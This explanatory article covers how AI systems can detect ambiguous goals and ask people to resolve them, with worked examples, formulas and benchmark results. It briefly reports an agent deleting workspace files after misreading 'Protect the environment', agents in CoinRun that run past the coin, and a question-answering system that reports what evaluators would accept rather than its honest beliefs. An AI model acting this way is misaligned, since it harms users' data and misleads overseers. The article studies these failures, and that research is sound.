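# Asking humans to settle ambiguous goals where interpretations disagree

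## How a goal stays ambiguous, and the proposal to ask

People tell AI systems what they want through examples, rewards and instructions, and these usually fit more than one goal. Several lines of research in machine learning and AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) take the same approach to this problem. The system keeps several candidate goals, looks for situations where they would lead it to act differently, and asks a person about those situations. It may ask for a label on a picture, a choice between two behaviours, or an answer in plain words. This assumes the person can give a meaningful answer, often about a situation nobody has met before.

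### The tank classifier

The usual illustration is a story in which the US Army wanted a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to spot tanks half hidden among trees. In the version that Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus published in 1992, researchers photographed a wood without tanks, then the same wood with tanks in it, and trained the network to tell the two sets apart. It did well, even on photographs held back from training, but it failed completely on a fresh batch. Eventually someone noticed that the tank pictures came from a sunny day and the empty woods from a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise sunshine.

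This probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects versions of the story, finds that they differ on nearly everything, including the decade, the number of photographs, whether the tanks were American, Soviet or plywood, and whether the weather, the time of day or the film development misled the network. None leads back to a primary source. The essay's best guess at an origin is a meeting in Los Angeles in the early 1960s, where the computer scientist Edward Fredkin suggested after a talk on a tank-detecting network that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have confirmed his suggestion, and later tellers stated it as fact. Alignment researchers have added variants. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, cites the Dreyfus article but puts the tanks under cloudy skies. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment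 for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, cite the same article for a story about Soviet tanks in sunshine and American tanks under cloud.

So the fable doesn't show how often such failures occur, and *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues that it exaggerates the danger for modern image classifiers, whose developers routinely vary the brightness of training pictures. But Taylor and colleagues relay a similar, real case from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich. His laboratory had prepared microscope slides of different types of bug on different days, and the classifier learned to sort the bugs by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

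People still tell the story because its logic is sound. Every training picture with a tank was taken on a sunny day, so the labels fit "tank" and "sunny day" equally well, and a thousand more photographs from the same two days would not separate them. The Dreyfus brothers doubted that this counts as a failure to generalise. In their view, one could equally say that the network had used a different definition from the start and that the new pictures only revealed the difference.

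Words can leave a goal ambiguous, just as pictures can. *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)* (2026) describes a test in which an AI agent with access to a computer's files was told to "Protect the environment." The agent deleted some of the files in its workspace. The testers presumably meant the planet. They conjecture from this single case that the agent took "environment" to mean the folder it was working in because it had already done so many file operations. The agent could have settled the matter with one question, which current language models are able to phrase.

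### Hypotheses, queries and beliefs

"Tank" and "sunny day" are both *goal hypotheses*, candidate accounts of what the person wants that are precise enough to judge outcomes or actions by. The *surviving hypotheses* are those consistent with everything the person has said or shown so far (called the version space in learning theory). A *query* is any request to a person for information about the goal, whether for a label, a comparison, a demonstrated action or an answer in words. In the fable, a photograph of a tank on a cloudy day is a good query because the two surviving hypotheses imply different labels for it, whereas they imply the same label for another tank in sunshine.

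For a system that acts rather than sorts pictures, a goal hypothesis usually takes the form of a *reward function*, a rule that gives each situation or course of behaviour a number for how good it is. The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong gives an example in *Reward splintering for AI design*. A system deals with people one after another, and each person then clicks either "I'm happy with that interaction" or "I'm disappointed with that interaction". The training data assign a reward of 1 to the happy click and 0 to the other. Later the system starts to track whether people smile, and finds that smiles and happy clicks coincide almost perfectly in its old data. A reward function that counts happy clicks and one that counts smiles now both fit that data. The two can give different rewards when a smiling person leaves without filling in the survey, or when a bored one clicks at random.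 Armstrong proposes that the system then ask for whatever information best distinguishes between reward functions that fit the data well but are hard to maximise together.

Survival is a crude test because it either keeps a hypothesis or eliminates it. *Belief updating* gives each hypothesis a probability instead. In an invented example, the system starts with 80 per cent on "sunny day", the simpler idea, and 20 per cent on "tank", and it assumes that people mislabel one picture in twenty. The original training pictures don't change these figures, because both hypotheses fit every picture equally well. Then a person labels a cloudy photograph "tank". The chance of that answer is 95 per cent if the person cares about tanks and 5 per cent if they care about sunshine. Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of the answer gives 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19 for "tank" and 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04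 for "sunny day". Rescaling these to add up to one puts "tank" at about 83 per cent, and a second cloudy tank with the same label raises it to 99. The system can recover from a wrong answer this way, whereas under the survival test a single wrong label permanently eliminates the right hypothesis.

### The basic loop

With these pieces the proposal fits in five steps:

1. Begin with a set of goal hypotheses.
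2. Discard those that contradict the examples, rewards or instructions received so far.
3. Find a case on which the surviving hypotheses disagree.
4. Ask a person about that case.
5. Discard the hypotheses that the answer contradicts, and return to step 3 until the survivors no longer disagree.

A short imaginary exchange between an AI and its programmer shows the loop at work. The AI starts with four hypotheses about what is good or bad. Two concern cancer and two concern QALYs, or quality-adjusted life years, a unit that health economists use for years of healthy life. The AI asks whether removing a tumour is good, and the programmer says yes. It then asks whether killing everyone is good, and the programmer says no. Each hypothesis implies its own pair of answers:

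| Goal hypothesis | Is removing a tumour good? | Is killing everyone good? |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer is good | No | No |
| Cancer is bad | Yes | Yes |
| QALYs are good | Yes | No |
| QALYs are bad | No | Yes |
| *The programmer's answer* | *Yes* | *No* |

The tumour question removes "cancer is good" and "QALYs are bad". That leaves "cancer is bad" and "QALYs are good", which would agree about nearly everything a hospital does. The question about killing everyone separates them, absurd as it looks, because a world without people has no cancer but also no years of healthy life. Only "QALYs are good" remains after that answer. Each question eliminated half of the remaining hypotheses, which is the most that a yes-or-no question can be guaranteed to eliminate.

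The exchange came with the caveat that the method works very badly if the set of hypotheses does not contain the one the person really wants. Suppose the programmer also believes that doctors must not treat patients who refuse treatment. None of the four hypotheses concerns consent, so the loop would run exactly as before and stop at "QALYs are good". With no disagreement left to ask about, the system would go on to treat people against their will. The assumption that the intended goal is among the hypotheses is called *realizability*, and much of what one can prove about asking depends on it. If it holds, and no mistaken answer eliminates the right hypothesis, the system either finds the goal or reports that it is still unsure, and both outcomes are tolerable. Even the four-item list required a good deal of work, because someone had to think of the hypotheses, and the programmer and the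 system had to mean the same thing by "killing everyone".

Two rival interpretations can both survive the loop even when both are on the list. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that answers questions about things its developers cannot observe, such as whether the sun was shining at a weather station that reports only temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Correct feedback in training equally rewards a system that reports its honest beliefs and one that gives whatever answer a human evaluator would judge to be true. The paper proves that no training strategy based on feedback about behaviour alone can be certain to produce the honest system, even if the feedback contains no errors. This limits the loop, because "what is true" and "what the person would call true" differ only where the person is wrong or cannot tell, and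 in those cases the person's answer cannot help to choose between them.

### Inductive ambiguity identification

The proposal entered alignment research as an open problem in the 2014 *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, where Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described it under the heading "Ambiguity Identification". Their example is a training set that labels many observations of happy humans as good and many observations of needlessly suffering humans as bad. The simplest rule that fits such data may be that human-shaped things which look happy are good, and a capable system could satisfy that rule by building large numbers of smiling puppets. The data would not rule this out, because nobody would have thought to include puppets labeled "bad". Soares and Fallenstein therefore asked how a system could detect the dimensions along which its training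 data give no information, and how it could generate queries, such as a puppet with a happy face, that resemble the earlier examples but differ along the ambiguous dimension.

Detecting gaps would not be enough, because any training set has countless gaps and most of them are trivial. Soares imagines a system that asks about wind patterns in its first week and differences in elevation in its second. By the time it asks whether the happy people need brains, the programmers have long since lost interest.

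Taylor and colleagues returned to the problem in 2016 under the name "inductive ambiguity identification", where induction means inferring a general rule from examples. They connected it to active learning, the branch of machine learning in which the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. The two are closely related, but a learner can be good at one and bad at the other. For example, if the tank classifier has settled on brightness, it might use its queries to find out exactly how bright a picture must be. It shows the user a series of grey rectangles, the user marks every one "not a tank", and the system concludes that a picture of a tank must be very bright. The queries have only made the wrong concept more precise. A human assistant with the same photographs would have noticed that the user could have meant either tanks or brightness, and asked which.

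Researchers normally judge a machine learning system by its average performance, but Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees of the form "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes." They conceded that this may seem extreme for the uses of machine learning at the time. But in a safety-critical system, they argued, a single small mistake can have catastrophic consequences, and a good average does not rule out such a mistake. Some standard results in learning theory, for example, limit the number of errors over *T* decisions to a multiple of the square root of *T*. Over a million decisions, that could mean a thousand errors. The error rate would be only 0.1 per cent, but one of those errors could be irreversible. For the same reason, Taylor and colleagues judged methods that are right about 95 per cent of the time to be insufficient.

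Relying on averages also assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. In the tank story, this fails once the Soviets learn about the classifier and start to disguise their tanks. A system that acts on its goal may reach unfamiliar cases even without an adversary. Soares cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that a system which optimises for some variables will often push the ones left out of its objective to extreme values. The happy-looking puppets are an example. The two readings of "happy humans" agree in almost all ordinary cases, so a test on a random sample of those cases would find almost no difference between them, but a system that searches for the highest-scoring outcome will move towards the cases where they disagree. This seems the best reason for the strict standard. The standard takes a great deal of human attention, so it would make little sense for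 a task like sorting holiday photographs. Taylor and colleagues cited as precedent a learning framework in which the system may answer "I don't know" and leave the case to a person.

A goal that was clear at first can become ambiguous when the system's model of the world changes. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and has the goal of standing at the right-hand end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. In the old model, "the right-hand end" and "three steps from the left-hand end" were the same cell, so no query could have distinguished them. In the new model they are neighbouring cells. de Blanc finds the right-hand end the more natural reading, and his method for translating the goal into the new model also picks it, but he considers one step short of the end just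 about defensible. The same ambiguity arises whenever features that always occurred together start to vary separately. In an interview with Filan (2022), *18 - Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong gave the example of training images in which every smiling face is captioned "happy" and every other face "sad". Once the system can change the captions, expression and caption are separate features, and a reward that had one obvious meaning could refer to either. Armstrong's group built a benchmark in which the system has to detect this separation and generate several candidates for what its reward might have meant.

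## Where rival interpretations come from, and which disagreements matter

In the exchange about tumours, a person had written down all four goal hypotheses beforehand. An explicit list is the simplest source of rival interpretations, and anyone can inspect it. But it contains only the misreadings its writer thought of, and in the tank story nobody had thought of the damaging one. Researchers have three ways to get hypotheses without writing each one down. They can put a probability distribution over the weights in a reward formula, train several neural networks separately, or train several networks and push them to differ.

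### Weights on a list of features

For example, a robot arm might carry coffee across a desk. Its designers score each movement on its speed, how level the cup stays, and how far the cup keeps from the laptop. The reward function multiplies each of these three features by a weight and adds the results. Every set of weights is a goal hypothesis, so three features give infinitely many hypotheses. The robot can spread its belief over all of them and update it with each answer the person gives. Realizability still fails if the person also cares about noise, which is not one of the features.

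Even with the right features, a person's demonstrations may not settle some of the weights. Suppose the cup passes the laptop at many different distances across the demonstrations. The person may not care about the distance, or may have been concentrating on not spilling. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a way for the robot to find such gaps. It simulates many policies (rules for choosing actions), some that take a given feature into account and some that ignore it, and records how much the feature varies in each group. If the demonstrations look more like the policies that ignore the feature, the robot names it, for example by saying "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations.

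*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses comparisons instead. The robot asks about the features that the person's earlier teaching left unclear, and tells the person which features to look at when answering. In simulation, these questions beat the standard method by up to 30.8 per cent when the robot could ask only a few. In a user study, choosing questions this way and telling people which features to look at each helped, and each made the other more useful.

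### Why separately trained networks may agree

When the input is a photograph, nobody can list all the features that might matter, so researchers let networks find them. They usually train an *ensemble* of several networks on the same examples from different random starting points, and treat each network as a hypothesis about the goal. Any case on which the networks disagree is a candidate to ask a human about.

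The networks may all learn the same thing. Training changes a network step by step to reduce its errors on the labelled examples. A pattern that is easy to compute, such as the average brightness of a picture, reduces the errors early, and once they are gone, little in the training pushes the network to learn the shape of a tank as well. Brightness is just as easy to learn from a different random start. Ten networks may therefore all learn to detect sunshine instead of tanks, and give the same confident wrong answer when shown a tank under cloud.

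Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, tested an ensemble of two networks on Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In their version of the training set, every waterbird appears against water and every landbird against land. The test set includes all four combinations of bird and background, and the score is the lowest accuracy among them. The ensemble scored 34.8 per cent, which is worse than chance. Using labelled test pictures to pick the better of the two networks raised the score only to 36.0 per cent, presumably because both networks were judging the background.

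### Training networks to differ

The method that Lee, Yao and Finn proposed, DivDis, needs one more ingredient: unlabelled pictures from the setting in which people will use the system. In their running example the training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, and the new setting includes cows in the desert. DivDis then works as follows:

1. Build one network with several *heads*, small final layers that share everything beneath them but each give their own answer.
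2. Train every head to label the training photographs correctly, so that each head is a surviving hypothesis.
3. On the unlabelled photographs, penalise any two heads whose answers carry information about each other.
4. Also penalise a head whose answers stray far from the expected mix of cows and camels. Otherwise a head could differ from the rest by calling every new picture a cow.
5. Rank the unlabelled photographs by how far apart the heads' answers are, and ask a person to label the top few (usually 16).
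6. Keep the head that gets most of these right.

Training therefore minimises E + λ₁M + λ₂B, where E is the heads' error on the labelled photographs, M is the *mutual information* between pairs of heads on the unlabelled ones, and B is the departure from the expected mix. The researchers set the weights λ₁ and λ₂.

Mutual information may seem a roundabout way to ask for disagreement. The reason for it shows up with four new photographs:

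| New photograph | Animal head | Background head | Reversed animal head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | Cow | Cow | Camel |
| Cow on sand | Cow | Camel | Camel |
| Camel on grass | Camel | Cow | Cow |
| Camel on sand | Camel | Camel | Cow |

The reversed head disagrees with the animal head every time, but it has learned nothing new, because it looks at the animal and gives the opposite answer. A large network could do this on the new photographs alone and still label the old ones correctly. Each head's answer determines the other's, so the two share one bit of mutual information, as two identical heads would. The animal head and the background head agree on half the photographs, and neither answer helps to predict the other, so their mutual information is zero, which is what DivDis rewards.

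DivDis scored 82.4 per cent on the bird photographs, against 34.8 for the ensemble. With four labels from the new setting, it did better than two retraining methods with 128. In another test, each picture joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, and one label was enough to pick the right head. DivDis also scored 90.4 per cent on tumour images from a hospital absent from the training data, against 86.7 for the next best method in the comparison.

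DivDis did less well on other tests. On a standard set of celebrity photographs, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0 per cent, while an existing method could reach 81.1 per cent when tuned with extra annotations. In a test with four equally predictive features, DivDis with four heads found the easiest feature almost perfectly, but its best head for the hardest feature scored 53.4 per cent, barely above chance.

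A person can also choose between interpretations without labelling a new case. Lee and colleagues also produced heat maps showing which part of an old training picture each head relied on. Both heads gave the same label, but one relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle, so anyone who knew the purpose could choose between them. This is close to asking the person directly which of the two they meant.

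### What the method depends on

DivDis depends heavily on what the unlabelled pictures contain. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, varied how often the misleading feature agreed with the right answer in those pictures. DivDis did best when they agreed half the time, as in the table above. D-BAT, a similar method that rewards outright disagreement, did best when they never agreed. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points away from the best mix. If the misleading feature always agrees with the right answer, every unlabelled picture is another cow on grass or camel on sand, and neither method can separate the animal from the background. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves a related limit for methods that learn from several environments. If the misleading feature behaves the same way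 in all of them, the intended feature can stay unidentifiable even with unlimited data, so a few varied environments may be more useful than many similar ones.

The unlabelled data also determine which hypotheses can be found. In his AXRP interview with Filan, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes pictures that show either a zero above a zero or a one above a one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but there are hundreds, because each curve of each digit would distinguish the classes equally well. Unlabelled pictures of a zero above a one separate the top digit from the bottom digit, whereas pictures with half a digit swapped would separate other features.

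Sometimes the case that reveals an ambiguity arises only long after a term is defined. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of death, which people once defined as the stopping of the heart. That definition worked while a stopped heart always came with permanent unresponsiveness. A police AI using it today would arrest heart transplant surgeons, but no ordinary case from before such surgery would have exposed the ambiguity.

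More heads do not seem to make up for poor data. Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful improvement beyond two, and DivDis got worse with as many as 64. The test with four features did need four heads, but most of these benchmarks contain only two obvious features. They also prove that a varied set of hypotheses need not include a good one. Two unlabelled photographs have four possible labellings. If the correct one is left out, the remaining three all differ from one another on at least one photograph, yet none gets more than one right. In general, *n* photographs allow 2*n* − 1 hypotheses that disagree with one another on at least half of them and still do no better than chance. In practice the method works because networks learn some patterns more readily than others, and this depends on their design and earlier training. Using the second-best network instead of the best lowered performance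 by up to 20 points.

A more recent method does not train the heads to differ. In *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) attach 100 heads to a reward model, a network that scores a chatbot's answers by how well people would like them. They add a different fixed, random network to each head, which tends to keep the heads apart. A new user then labels a few examples, and each mistake a head makes on them multiplies its weight by about 0.37, a form of belief updating. Across 32 sets of preferences, accuracy improved by 20 per cent. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, five examples per category raised a small model's accuracy only from 88.4 to 88.5 per cent and ten raised it to 89.7, though the best possible weighting would have reached 93.1. Reweighting brought no gain on four datasets where the setting changed rather than the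 users' tastes. The paper's explanation is that probably no mixture of the heads could express the right answer.

The same approach can produce rival goals for a system that acts. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns a reward by reaching a coin. In training the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" fitted equally well. When the researchers moved the coin, agents sometimes missed it and ran on to the end. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, let an agent explore 50 levels with moved coins and gave it no reward there. Their algorithm then produced two candidate reward functions, along with a picture that scored highly under each, and a person could settle the matter by pointing at one picture. Their results on new levels were:

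| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| Maximises the average of both candidates, without asking | 65.4% |
| Maximises the candidate the person chose | 71.7% |

The answer improved the result by about six points compared with hedging between the candidates. The test covered only one game, and the company that ran it owns the algorithm, but the result shows the whole loop working on goals rather than labels.

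### Edge cases and rival ideas

A system that considers only one interpretation can still generate many questions, as with the grey rectangles. Active learning usually requests labels for the examples the model is least certain about, which for a brightness classifier are pictures of middling brightness. A picture of a tank under heavy cloud falls well outside that range, and the classifier labels it confidently but wrongly. The system therefore never requests a label for the one picture that would reveal the rival interpretation.

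How often this happens seems to depend on what the network has learned beforehand. *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) applied the usual rule to the original bird photographs, in which 95 per cent of birds match their background. Networks pretrained on a large general collection of images selected the mismatched birds far more often than chance, and needed only a fifth as many labels as networks trained on randomly chosen pictures. Networks without that pretraining gained nothing from the rule, and some did worse. A likely reason is that pretraining had made bird type and background easy to tell apart inside the network, so that a landbird on water gave it conflicting evidence and lowered its confidence.

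That's good news for current systems, nearly all of which start from general training. But the test was easier than the tank story because one in twenty training pictures already broke the pattern, and because the networks selected from a pool of real photographs, so their queries could not include grey rectangles.

Asking the right question may not be enough either. The basic loop discards any interpretation the answer contradicts, which is easy with a written list, but a single network has no such list. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, point out that developers usually add the new answers to the old examples and train again. Ten answers among ten thousand examples make up about 0.1 per cent of what the training optimises. A large network can also memorise the ten as exceptions and go on judging everything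 else by the background.

Their remedy is to keep the new answers separate from the old examples and use them as a test. Training favours networks that also get the new answers right after a step of learning from the old examples. This raised accuracy on the rare combinations by up to 29.9 per cent on the bird photographs and 24.0 per cent on a set of online comments. DivDis instead avoids the problem by using the answers only to choose between heads that are already trained.

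### Labels, outcomes and actions

Two hypotheses can disagree over a label (is this a tank?), over how good an outcome is, or over what to do. An invented robot gardener with the instruction "Get rid of the weeds" shows why it helps to keep these apart. It has an hour to spend, and two goal hypotheses have survived. The numbers say how good each job would be:

| Goal hypothesis | Is a dandelion on the path a weed? | Weed the vegetable bed | Weed the path | Do nothing |
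|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every plant that nobody sowed | Yes | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Remove only plants that crowd the vegetables, and spare other wild flowers | No | 8 | −4 | 0 |

The hypotheses differ on the dandelion's label and on the value of each job. But weeding the vegetable bed is the better job under either hypothesis, so the gardener can start work without asking. A system that asked whenever its hypotheses gave different labels or scores would have interrupted the person unnecessarily.

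An hour later the bed is clean. Now the gardener should weed the path if the goal is "remove every plant that nobody sowed", but leave it alone if the goal is "spare other wild flowers". Only the available actions have changed, not the hypotheses or their values. A gardener that asks only when its hypotheses disagree about what to do has to check again whenever its options change. If the person is about to leave for the day, it might also do well to ask early.

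### Rewards that differ only on paper

Some disagreements over value never turn into disagreements over action. Doubling every reward is the obvious example, because it leaves every choice as it was. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogue less obvious ones. A classic is *potential shaping*, which turns a reward function R₁ into another, R₂, by the rule

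R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here s is the situation before an action a, and s′ is the situation after it. Φ assigns an arbitrary number to each situation, except that situations where the task is over get zero. The factor γ is just below one, which makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner can reach its charger through the corridor or through the kitchen. R₁ gives 10 points for arriving and subtracts 3 for entering the kitchen, where the floor is wet. If Φ is 4 for the corridor and zero elsewhere, and we ignore γ, R₂ gives 4 points for entering the corridor but only 6 for reaching the charger from there. The corridor route earns 10 points under both functions and the kitchen route earns 7, so both functions lead to the same behaviour. This works for any choice of Φ, because the rule subtracts on departure whatever it adds on arrival. Asking someone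 how good it is for the robot to be in the corridor would separate R₁ from R₂, but the answer wouldn't change which route the robot should take.

Other reward functions are equivalent only as long as the environment behaves the same way. Suppose an action has two equally likely results. A reward function that gives 10 points for one result and none for the other gives the action the same expected value as a function that gives 5 points for both. If the probabilities change, the best action can differ between the two functions.

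Skalse and colleagues judge ambiguity by how the reward will be used. They consider a source of data good enough for a task if any two reward functions that would produce the same data also produce the same result in that task. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) sets a stricter standard. It treats two reward functions as equivalent only if they lead to the same best policies in every possible task, and calls any remaining difference "merely representational". Demonstrations in a single task can't meet that standard, since infinitely many reward functions fit them.

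The amount of ambiguity left by demonstrations also depends on how the person chooses. The standard assumption is the Boltzmann-rational answer model, in which people usually pick the better option but err more often when the options are close. For such a person, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ by potential shaping, a reshuffling between chance results like the one above, or both.

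*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) shows that different reward functions for a language model can be equivalent. Adding a number to the reward that depends only on the user's prompt, such as 100 points for every answer to a question about cookery, changes neither people's predicted choices between answers nor the best policy.

This suggests that questions should distinguish between groups of equivalent reward functions rather than between individual ones. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*. Their method outperformed a leading method that tries to determine every weight, both in simulated robotics and on language data. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) similarly defines the information in an answer relative to how the reward will be used.

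### A measure of conflict between rewards

Armstrong's work on reward splintering includes a formula that picks out disagreements over what to do. It compares what a system could achieve for each candidate reward function separately with what it could achieve for a mixture of them all:

Σ f(r)·m(r) − m(Σ f(r)·r)

- r is a candidate reward function, and Σ adds up over all the candidates.
- f(r) says how well r fits. It equals exp(−d − c), where d is the distance between r and the known rewards on the labelled data, and c is the complexity of r.
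- m(r) is the highest expected value of r that the system could reach if it did nothing but maximise r.
- Σ f(r)·r is the mixture, a single reward function that adds up all the candidates, each multiplied by its f(r).

For the gardener, suppose both hypotheses match the data perfectly and are equally complex, with d = 0 and c = 0.69, so f is 0.5 for each. In the first hour, the best achievable values are 10 and 8, so the first term is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 9. Weeding the bed also earns 9 under the mixture, so the measure is 0. In the second hour, the best values are 6, from weeding the path, and 0, from leaving it alone, so the first term is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 = 3. Under the mixture, weeding the path earns 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 and leaving it alone earns 0. The higher value is 1, so the measure is 3 − 1 = 2.

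The measure is never negative, and it is zero exactly when one policy is best under every candidate, however much the candidates' labels and reward values differ. When the f values sum to one and serve as probabilities, the measure equals what decision theorists call the expected value of perfect information. The gardener would gain two points on average by learning before the second hour which hypothesis is right. When the measure exceeds some threshold, Armstrong would have the system act cautiously or ask a person, though he expects asking to stop helping once a system is capable enough.

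The threshold is hard to set because multiplying all the rewards by ten multiplies the measure by ten without changing anyone's behaviour, so the candidates need a common scale first. The preference for simple candidates can also hide a serious conflict. If sparing wild flowers were 2.3 units more complex than the rival idea, its f would drop from 0.5 to 0.05, and the measure in the second hour would fall from 2 to 0.2, even if the person had always wanted the wild flowers spared. A candidate left out of the sum contributes nothing, so the measure would always be zero for a gardener with only one idea of a weed.

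## How the next question is chosen

The gardener with two ideas about weeds has only one question to ask, but a robot that has to learn three weights could show a person any two of a huge number of movements and ask which is better. Most of those pairs would teach it very little, so it needs an *acquisition function*, a formula that scores the possible questions so that the robot can ask the best one. Researchers have proposed several, and the best question under one formula can be useless under another.

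Most of them need a prediction of how a person with a given goal would answer. In the notation below, ω is a goal hypothesis, Q is a query and q is an answer, so P(q | Q, ω) is the chance that a person whose goal is ω answers q. When the query shows two trajectories (sequences of situations and actions, such as two ways for a car to change lanes), the prediction usually comes from the Boltzmann-rational model. If the trajectories have rewards R₁ and R₂ under ω, the chance that the person picks the first is

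exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

If two trajectories have equal rewards, the person picks at random. If the first trajectory's reward is higher by 0.2, they pick it 55 per cent of the time, and if it is higher by 3, about 95 per cent.

### Committee disagreement

In a simple method, the system asks about the case where the surviving hypotheses' predictions split most evenly. With ten hypotheses, a five-five split is ideal, and a question is pointless if all ten predict the same answer.

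Votes ignore confidence, however. Suppose five hypotheses give "yes" a 51 per cent chance and the other five give it 49. The vote splits evenly, but the hypotheses hardly disagree, and the person's answer would say almost nothing about which is right. A finer measure compares each member's probabilities with the committee's average:

D(Q) = (1/m) Σ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

Here m is the number of members, pᵢ is the set of probabilities that member i gives to the possible answers, and p̄ is the average of these sets. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, which is zero when they are the same. D is close to zero for the 51-49 committee. D is also easy to compute for an ensemble of neural networks, because it can be computed from their predictions alone.

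### Volume removal

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) uses a different rule, *volume removal*, to choose comparisons for a simulated self-driving car. The rule scores each comparison by how much of the current belief the answer is likely to remove.

The tank example shows what "remove" means here. The system started with 20 per cent on "tank" and 80 per cent on "sunny day", and the label "tank" on a cloudy photograph turned these into 0.19 and 0.04. Before rescaling, only 0.23 of the original belief was left, so the answer had removed 0.77. The opposite label would have removed 0.23. The system doesn't know in advance which label it will get, so it weights each amount by the chance of that label, which gives 0.23 × 0.77 + 0.77 × 0.23, or about 0.35. In general the expected amount is

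V(Q) = 1 − Σ P(q | Q)²,

where the sum runs over the possible answers and P(q | Q) is the chance of answer q averaged over all the hypotheses. With two possible answers, V is highest when both are equally likely, and then it equals 0.5.

Sadigh and colleagues found that their method reached the desired reward function faster than methods that did not choose their queries actively or did not build them from scratch. They also tested it with real people. But in *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) pointed out a flaw in the formula. Suppose the robot shows the same trajectory twice and asks which one the person prefers. The person can only guess, so each answer has a probability of one half and V reaches its maximum of 0.5. Yet the question is worthless, because either answer halves the probability of every hypothesis, and rescaling then restores exactly the belief the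 robot had before.

The flaw arises because V depends only on how unpredictable the answer is. An answer can be unpredictable because the hypotheses predict different answers or because the person has no idea what to say. According to Bıyık and colleagues, volume removal works in practice only because the best query is hard to find. Search programs usually get stuck at a local optimum instead, and that query often happens to be informative.

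Even when the two trajectories differ, the difference may be too small for a person to judge. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, with every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely to be right. Volume removal can lead it to ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. A correct answer would eliminate half of the range, but hardly anyone could give one.

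### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues proposed *information gain* instead, the expected fall in the robot's uncertainty about the goal. The measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is zero bits when one possibility is certain and one bit when two are equally likely. Information gain can be written in two equivalent ways:

I(Q) = H(ω) − E[H(ω | q)] = H(q | Q) − E[H(q | Q, ω)]

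E stands for an average. The left-hand version is the definition. It takes the robot's uncertainty about the goal before the answer and subtracts the average uncertainty afterwards. The right-hand version shows why the formula avoids the flaw. It takes the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's goal, which is the person's own indecision. So a query scores well when the robot can't predict the answer but the person would find it easy to give.

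The table compares three queries for a robot that has two equally likely hypotheses, "prefers slow" and "prefers fast". The probabilities are invented.

| Query | Chance of picking the slower option if the person prefers slow | The same if the person prefers fast | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same speed twice | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| Two nearly equal speeds | 55% | 45% | 0.5 | 0.01 bits |
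| Two very different speeds | 95% | 5% | 0.5 | 0.71 bits |

Volume removal gives all three questions the same score because the robot thinks both answers to each are equally likely. Information gain scores the third much higher than the other two.

*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) had already used the same formula outside robotics, for machine learning in general, and interpreted it as a search for the query on which the hypotheses disagree most about the answer. For a committee with equally weighted members, the formula is identical to the measure D above. A committee that reports probabilities therefore avoids the twin-trajectory flaw too.

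Bıyık and colleagues first compared information gain with volume removal on simulated users. Information gain learned faster in all four tasks, and the simulated users gave fewer wrong answers. Adding an "About Equal" option improved volume removal because identical trajectories no longer got the top score, but it still did worse than information gain.

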